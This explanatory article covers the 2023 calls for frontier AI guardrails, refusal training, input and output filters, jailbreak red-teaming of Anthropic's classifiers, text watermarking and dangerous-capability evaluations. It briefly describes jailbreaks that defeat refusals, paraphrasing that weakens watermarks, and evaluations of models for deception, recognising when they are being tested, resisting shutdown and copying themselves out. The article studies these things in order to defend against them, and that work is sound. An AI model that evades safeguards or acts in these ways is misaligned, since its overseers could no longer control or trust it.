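# The 2023 calls for guardrails on frontier AI, and what such guardrails could be in practice

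## What was asked for in 2023

In 2023 researchers, company heads and governments called for "guardrails" on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the broad sense that covers these calls, a guardrail is any rule or technical measure meant to keep the development or use of an AI system within stated limits. Examples include a filter on a chatbot's answers, a safety test before a product launch, a government licence and a complete halt to development. The calls followed the success of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI introduced in November 2022, and OpenAI's release of a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

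### Models, weights and access

Nearly all the proposals concern foundation models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adopts the usual definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind chatbots start by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (internal numbers, often billions of them) to make better predictions more likely. When training ends, the weights contain whatever the model has learned.

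The code, which is separate from the weights, is the comparatively short program that trains the model, or that later combines the weights with a user's text to produce an answer. Code without weights gives an untrained model. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. For instance, a company might fine-tune a general model on labelled examples of propaganda to make it better at detecting propaganda.

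Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters to policy because it is large, expensive and, in principle, countable. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, according to Anderljung and colleagues, but vastly less to run. Far more people could therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

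The other basic distinction is who can get the weights. GPT-4 is a closed model, which outsiders can use only through a service that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI can filter requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. People often call such models "open-source", but "open-weight" is a narrower and clearer term. In software, "open-source" means that anyone may read, change and pass on a program's source code. The term fits AI models only loosely, because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading billions of weights, as a programmer can by reading source code, and because some developers attach licences that restrict use. Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" for any model that is freely available online, even if its licence is restrictive.

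### March to May: a list of demands and a warning

The first of the large public calls came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a longer programme, with these items as a minimum:

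- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance records and watermarks, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

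These proposals work in very different ways. Tracking computing power could prevent a model from being built, while liability applies only after someone has been harmed. Research funding is useful but doesn't restrict any system.

The letter's signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but not everyone who signed supported the whole programme. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them he "disagreed with almost every line".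 Others wanted to make it easier for companies to be cautious, to prod regulators, or to get the public to pay attention.

They disagreed even more about regulation. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise training data and methods, but did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand favoured oversight committees and less public access to the largest models, and thought a cap on model size might work for some kinds of training data. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wanted strong rules for industry that did not restrict research. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT raised, with varying certainty, the idea of regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, a software specialist who worried most about extinction,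 thought nobody could safely develop anything above GPT-4.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, without peer review. Their sample is small and was recruited partly through their own university, and they acknowledge its sampling bias. The paper cannot show what share of the signatories held each view, but it does show that some of them had incompatible policies in mind. Perilli's preferred rule would let the leading companies continue, while Koppel's would shut down their main line of work.

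The next call avoided this trouble by asking for less. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had recommended licensing to a US Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier. According to a short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, the statement was meant to open up discussion of severe risks that people found hard to raise. Its brevity helped bring in the heads of companies that the March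 letter had asked to stop, but also left the Statement on AI Risk, as people came to call it, without any proposed measures. A signatory could therefore endorse it while opposing every item on the March list.

### July to November: standards, promises and a declaration

The most detailed proposal of the year, *Frontier AI Regulation*, appeared in July. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorses every claim, according to a note on the first page. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples include enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because several of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether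 a given model has such a capability.

Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulation on three problems, one of which they call the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly (they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this). Users also keep discovering abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably. Developers may therefore miss important capabilities when they test a model before release, and they will miss more if the rules don't require testing.

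The deployment safety problem is that harm is hard to prevent once people are using the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. It is also often unclear from a request whether the user intends harm, since persuasive writing is useful for both office memos and propaganda campaigns.

Another problem is proliferation. Capabilities can spread if developers publish weights, thieves steal them, or competitors reproduce results. Researchers released an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, about two years after DeepMind announced the original. About three months after ChatGPT's launch, Stanford researchers made a rougher copy for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked within a week of its announcement. Later research suggested that models trained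 to imitate ChatGPT this way are less capable than the original, so $600 understates the cost of copying a leading model. But once someone else had paid to train the base model, an outsider could build on it for little money.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three building blocks for addressing these problems. The first is a process for writing safety standards and revising them as the technology changes. The second is visibility into what developers are doing, which regulators would gain through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification to fines by a supervisory authority to a licence requirement for releasing, or even developing, a frontier model. The three depend on one another because a regulator needs written standards to enforce and enough information to detect breaches.

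"Frontier AI Regulation" also proposes a first set of standards, intended to provide "some guardrails" on development and deployment. Developers would assess each model's risks, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information came in. The paper concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for use in regulation and that licensing could be too burdensome for the systems of 2023. It also acknowledges that regulation can entrench incumbents, which is notable because several of its authors worked at leading AI companies.

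Later the same month the Biden administration obtained promises directly from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to subject models to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks as well as a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The other two commitments,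 to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are closer to statements of purpose.

The scope clause greatly weakened these commitments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. This excluded every product already on sale, and a company behind the leaders could keep releasing new models that weren't covered. A second group of companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). By then, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) had set the threshold at the most advanced model the company itself had produced, so the commitments could cover a smaller firm's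 next big model.

The change of scope did not close a gap in the July text. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, had observed that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could test thoroughly, find something alarming, release the model anyway, and still have kept its red-teaming commitment.

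By September the Future of Life Institute had made its demands more specific. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it recommended compulsory registration of large accumulations of computing resources, rigorous audits of powerful systems, and deployment licences that a developer could obtain only by proving its system safe, secure and ethical. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, complained on the same occasion that six months of talk had produced no new laws.

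On 1 November, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and assigns developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on it, which might differ from country to country. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but did not require them to change anything. The summit period also produced more tangible results. A minister's statement to the UK Parliament lists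 a new British AI Safety Institute, set up to test models, and an international report on the state of the science, led by Bengio.

Even the meaning of "frontier" varied between these texts. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better. The governments at Bletchley included narrow systems if their capabilities were harmful and matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models. Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any yet released.

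### Where a guardrail sits

The word "guardrail" also had no fixed meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* uses it for the whole set of standards for building and releasing models, for limits on who may use a released model and for what, and for restrictions that a developer updates as it learns more. The paper also quotes Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute, who wanted "guardrails" around the models under construction and the computing power used to build them. The table sorts the main measures from the 2023 proposals by the point at which they would take effect.

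| Point of action | Measures proposed or promised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Tracking of large pools of computing power; a halt above a set level of capability | Future of Life Institute |
| | A licence to develop | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Before release | Red-teaming | White House |
| | Outside scrutiny; a licence to deploy | Anderljung and colleagues |
| During use | Identity checks on customers; bans on certain applications; limits on fine-tuning | Anderljung and colleagues |
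| | Marks on synthetic images and sound | White House |
| After release | Repeated risk assessments; the ability to withdraw a model quickly | Anderljung and colleagues |
| | Rewards for reporting flaws | White House |
| | Liability for harm | Future of Life Institute |

The position matters because someone must be able to carry out each measure. A developer can check its customers' identities only while they use the model on its servers, and it can withdraw a model only if nobody else has a copy. Anderljung and colleagues therefore concluded that developers should hold back the weights of a frontier model until release appears sufficiently safe.

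### Four questions for any proposal

A call for guardrails becomes a control when it specifies what to measure, the threshold at which the rule applies, what happens then, and who checks. This test is our own and does not come from the 2023 documents. Two demands from the March letter illustrate it.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it didn't list harms to measure or tests to run. The threshold comes from criminal trials, where jurors apply it to evidence about a past event. An assessor of an AI system would have to apply it to everything the system might do in the hands of millions of users. A footnote cites as precedent an OECD principle that AI systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a laxer standard because a product with a real but tolerable risk can meet it. The letter says developers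 should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable, so a system that failed would presumably go unbuilt, but it sets out no procedure for stopping one. It does say that independent outside experts would do the checking, but it leaves open who would appoint them and whether they could refuse approval.

The demand to halt training above GPT-4 does much better. It sets a threshold (GPT-4), a consequence (training stops) and a minimum duration, and it calls for a government moratorium if the companies do not act quickly. Its weakness is that "more powerful" is not a measurable quantity. The institute suggested training compute as a stand-in, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much it had used for GPT-4, so other developers had no official figure to stay below. The signatories also wanted the halt to be "public and verifiable", but they named no body to verify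 it and no records for that body to inspect.

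## Limits on what a model says: refusal training, filters and watermarks

Engineers in 2023 already used the word "guardrail" more narrowly than the open letters did, to mean a mechanism that constrains what a language model writes. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit of the same name, which the chip company NVIDIA had released in April. The paper's examples include keeping a chatbot off harmful topics, making it follow a fixed sequence of questions and holding it to a particular style. Much of this has nothing to do with public safety, as when a bank wants its assistant to discuss mortgages and stay out of politics.

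Rebedea and colleagues separate "embedded" rails, which a developer trains into the model, from "programmable" rails, which run as software around it. An embedded rail is part of the weights, so changing it takes more training, and every copy of the weights includes it. A programmable rail is quick to rewrite but protects only the copy of the model it surrounds. Watermarks, by contrast, leave the content of an answer alone and make its origin detectable.

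### Refusal training

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If asked for help with a burglary, it continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

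1. Contractors write example answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors rank them. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. It gives each answer a single score.
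4. The first model answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a score two points higher for A means about 88%.

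Developers teach a model to refuse by including harmful requests in its training prompts and rewarding polite refusals over helpful answers. Either human raters or another model can judge the answers. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. Instead, an AI system compared answers using a short list of written principles. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar method, in which a GPT-4 classifier checked answers against a written rubric and supplied an extra reward, both for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe.

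The second reward is there because a model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta therefore tracked both the violation rate (how often an answer breaks the safety policy) and the false refusal rate (how often the model refuses a harmless prompt). Lowering one tends to raise the other. Meta added borderline examples to the training data to teach the model which prompts to refuse and which to answer, and found that its 8-billion-weight model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-weight model to reach comparable safety.

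The wording of some requests doesn't show whether the user means harm, so neither a full answer nor a refusal is clearly right. In 2025 OpenAI moved away from training models to choose between the two. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness, so the model can give general information and leave out the actionable details. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer on such dual-use prompts and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse.

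Refusal training works well when people ask plainly for harmful content. Rebedea and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo harmful prompts from existing research collections, and it blocked 93% of them without any added software. The training works less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of the jailbreaks it was given. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the exact gap means little, but it is large enough to explain why companies added a second layer of safeguards.

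### Filters on requests and answers

The NeMo Guardrails toolkit sits between the user and the model. To keep a conversation on topic, it prompts a language model to reduce each message to a short standard phrase, such as "ask about politics", and looks for that phrase in a script that the developer has written. The bot declines if the script calls for it. To block harmful content, the toolkit uses separate prompts to have a language model check whether the user's request and the draft answer are acceptable. The user sees the answer only if both checks pass.

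With both checks on, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts, up from 93%. It also blocked 2% of the helpful ones. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety and recommend combining it with rails trained into the model.

In December 2023, Meta took another approach with Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 fine-tuned only to check conversations against a written policy. The model reads the policy and a conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the category of any violation. The policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, self-harm, and criminal planning. Developers can substitute their own categories because the policy is part of the model's input.

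Llama Guard classifies requests and answers as separate tasks because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. A filter that checked only questions would let through this answer, which falls under criminal planning.

Llama Guard's training data had few examples of some harms. Meta's staff labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and used three quarters of them for training, but only 89 prompts in the whole set concerned self-harm and 166 concerned weapons. A survey, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), argues more generally that Llama Guard is not guaranteed to be reliable, because its verdicts depend on how well a language model understands the categories.

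### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed tests of such filters, which it built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (such as explaining school chemistry) and what is not (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and software makes more by translating and rewording them. Two classifiers then learn from the examples. One checks the user's input, and the other rescores the answer after every token, so it can cut the answer off partway.

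The two tests used different systems. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to deploy it.

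Sharma and colleagues tested the second system, which was meant for real use, against automated jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of the training data. It blocked 95% of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The first system withstood thousands of hours of human attack and the second was tolerable for customers, but the 2025 paper doesn't show that either system did both.

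*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed most of that gap. Its filter judges each answer together with the request that led to it, which exposes content that looks innocent alone. The filter works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing. By the paper's estimate for one open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only the exchanges the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier.

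The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
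| One filter reading request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added computing is large and credible. If the previous generation added about as much computing as the 2025 system did, the final version adds less than 1%. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the two-stage version before it, testers would have found one or two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. However, in about 1,700 hours, no tester found an attack that made the final version answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

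All these results come from Anthropic's own staff, and they cover one group of weapons rather than harmful content in general. People have repeatedly got around both refusal training and filters, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

### Why small error rates matter

Even with a false refusal rate well under 1%, a filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are much rarer. A hypothetical service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. On an average day it stops 95 harmful requests and misses five. It also blocks about 40,000 harmless ones, so roughly one blocked request in 420 is harmful.

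A perfect catch rate would stop five more harmful requests a day but leave the 40,000 false blocks unchanged. Cutting the false block rate to 0.05% would reduce them to about 5,000. At the 2% rate that Rebedea and colleagues measured in 2023, the service would turn away 200,000 harmless requests a day. The false refusal rate largely determines whether a company that needs to keep its customers can leave a filter on, and how strict that filter can be.

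The same arithmetic limits what a company can conclude about a person from a blocked request. If 419 of every 420 blocked requests are innocent, one block does not justify closing an account, let alone calling the police.

### Watching accounts as well as requests

A company that runs a model on its own servers can improve on filtering single requests by looking for patterns in each account's activity. Suppose the invented service has 500,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and its staff review any account that the filter blocks three times in a day. If false blocks fell at random, only about 35 innocent accounts would reach the reviewers, while someone who sent three harmful requests would have an 86% chance of reaching them. Staff could review the flagged accounts in a morning instead of trying to check all 40,000 blocked requests.

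False blocks affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher might trip the filter every day while most users never do. The company therefore has to store flagged conversations and have a person read them before it acts, which reduces users' privacy somewhat. Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another under a new name. The identity checks that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 would address that.

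*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports on a July 2026 meeting about the safety commitments that developers of general-purpose models have signed. At the meeting, the European Commission's AI Office explained that developers can analyse how people use a model as part of their monitoring after release, because usage reveals things that earlier tests do not. This monitoring isn't possible when people run downloaded weights, because they send no requests to the developer.

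### How a text watermark works

Filters are meant to block harmful text. Watermarks let a reader with the right tool detect that a machine wrote a text, which is useful against fake reviews, propaganda or cheating. On watermarking, the voluntary commitments of July 2023 covered only images and sound. Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels in which to hide a signal.

The best-known method for text dates from January of that year. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide the signal in the choice of words. Each time the model is about to produce a token, the software does the following:

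1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green share is called γ (gamma).
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, from the adjusted scores.

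The split changes with every preceding token, so no word is always favoured and a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person writing without the key hits green tokens at about the rate γ, while the watermarked model hits them more often. The test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

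In a text of 200 tokens (T = 200) with half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5), chance alone would produce an average of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. A surplus that large would occur by chance in roughly one in 100 million texts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a text machine-made when z exceeds 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens in a 200-token passage. In their experiment with a small open model and δ = 2, watermarked passages of that length averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The chance of wrongly flagging a human text at that threshold is about 3 in 100,000. The base rate matters here too, because a checker that screened 10 million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 300.

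The method is weak where the model has little choice of words. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the bonus raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a 99.9% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", it still appears more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word, but it leaves little signal in computer code, quotations and short factual answers.

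Edits weaken the signal gradually. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified scheme where the model never uses red tokens, replacing 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way possible would still leave z at about 6.3. A full paraphrase can weaken the signal much more because it replaces nearly all the tokens.

### SynthID and watermarks at scale

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, used in Google's Gemini products since 2024, changes the model's word choices less. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens, and picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score higher than they would by chance.

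This need not distort the text. Suppose the model gives "big" a 60% chance and "large" 40%, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "big" 36% of the time. They differ 48% of the time, and the key then determines which one is used, favouring each word equally often across all possible keys and contexts. So "big" is chosen 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without the watermark. SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the watermark signal but does not preserve these probabilities.

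*Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google tested its text watermark on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings. It also reports that editing and paraphrasing weaken detection. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Watermarking works at large scale, but a missing watermark doesn't show where a text came from, because the text may have been written by a person, by a model that doesn't use watermarks, or by one that does and then heavily edited.

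### The duty to label AI content

Marking AI output became mandatory in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took effect. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule covers audio, images, video and text, according to a United Nations University analysis. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026).

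About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Anthropic, one of them, says that every Claude model launched in the EU from that date marks its text worldwide. Its watermark builds on SynthID-Text, and users cannot turn it off. OpenAI also signed, and it marks images and sound. Search Engine Journal found that, as of August, OpenAI did not list text among the formats it marks. IBTimes UK attributes the delay in marking text to worries about false positives and competition.

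Claude's watermark shows that the model produced the wording, not that it supplied the ideas. A press release that a person drafted and Claude tidied up can therefore carry the mark, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out, although the EU AI Act exempts such light editing. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with an article written entirely by AI, which a publisher may run without a visible label. The Act allows this if a person has reviewed the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

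Users objected loudly to Claude's watermark, mainly because they thought it would spoil code and could identify them. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the quality complaint by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. It lowered the correctness of one model's code by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. Detection on code was barely better than guessing, which is a stronger objection to watermarking code than the loss of quality.

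The privacy complaint is harder to settle. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, and Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person. But a company that gave each customer a different key could identify the customer behind a text by checking which key matched its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this couldn't be detected by testing from outside the company, so they want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys.

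Outsiders can struggle to confirm that a watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks, to copy a number and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the favoured word depend on the digits just before it. The first ten versions of the test found no such effect. In a redesigned test, the chance of the favoured word varied by 57 percentage points with the digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the numbers. This broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. He also found an equally large variation in an open model with no watermark. By November Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked, and when Desyatirikov tested them again,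 one showed a variation the same size as Fable's. This favours a watermark as the explanation, but he still does not consider the question settled.

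## Tests for dangerous capabilities and rules tied to the results

Refusal training and filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so a developer needs to know how dangerous a model is before deciding how heavily to guard it. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a test shows a stated capability. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree in advance on what to do if it does.

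### From test result to decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the case for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. The researchers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which very few existing tests addressed.

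The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-attack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness (which includes telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (escaping and running copies of itself elsewhere).

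As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends unprompted. A developer following this rule has to show that its controls would stop customers who intend harm, and can't call a model safe merely because most customers mean well.

Before training a model, developers would test smaller or earlier ones to try to forecast its results. They would then test the model itself at regular intervals during training, before release and after it. After a worrying result, they could study the cause, change the training method, train a weaker model instead, or delay or halt the training run. Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and auditors to test models too, although a developer's own staff know a model best and have the fullest access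 to it. ARC Evals, a testing group that later became the non-profit METR, had already checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

Two months later Anderljung and colleagues attached a response to each possible finding, with invented examples:

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even if users later enhance the model | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
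| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks and banned uses |
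| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release; protect the weights from theft and consider deleting them |

The row on uncertainty keeps a developer from treating a failure to find dangerous capabilities as proof that a model has none. Under this scheme, a model with an inconclusive result must go through a period of monitored use before it counts as safe.

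Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. They say outside testers need expertise, time, money and enough access to test the model as real users would encounter it, because a test without these can give false assurance. After release, developers would run a lighter assessment about every three months. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed that leading laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities before release, and 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

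### The first if-then commitments

Anthropic turned the idea into company policy on 19 September 2023. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but add no significant risk. ASL-3 was for models that would add such risk. Each higher level required stricter security and controls on use. Anthropic would pause if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the standard for their level.

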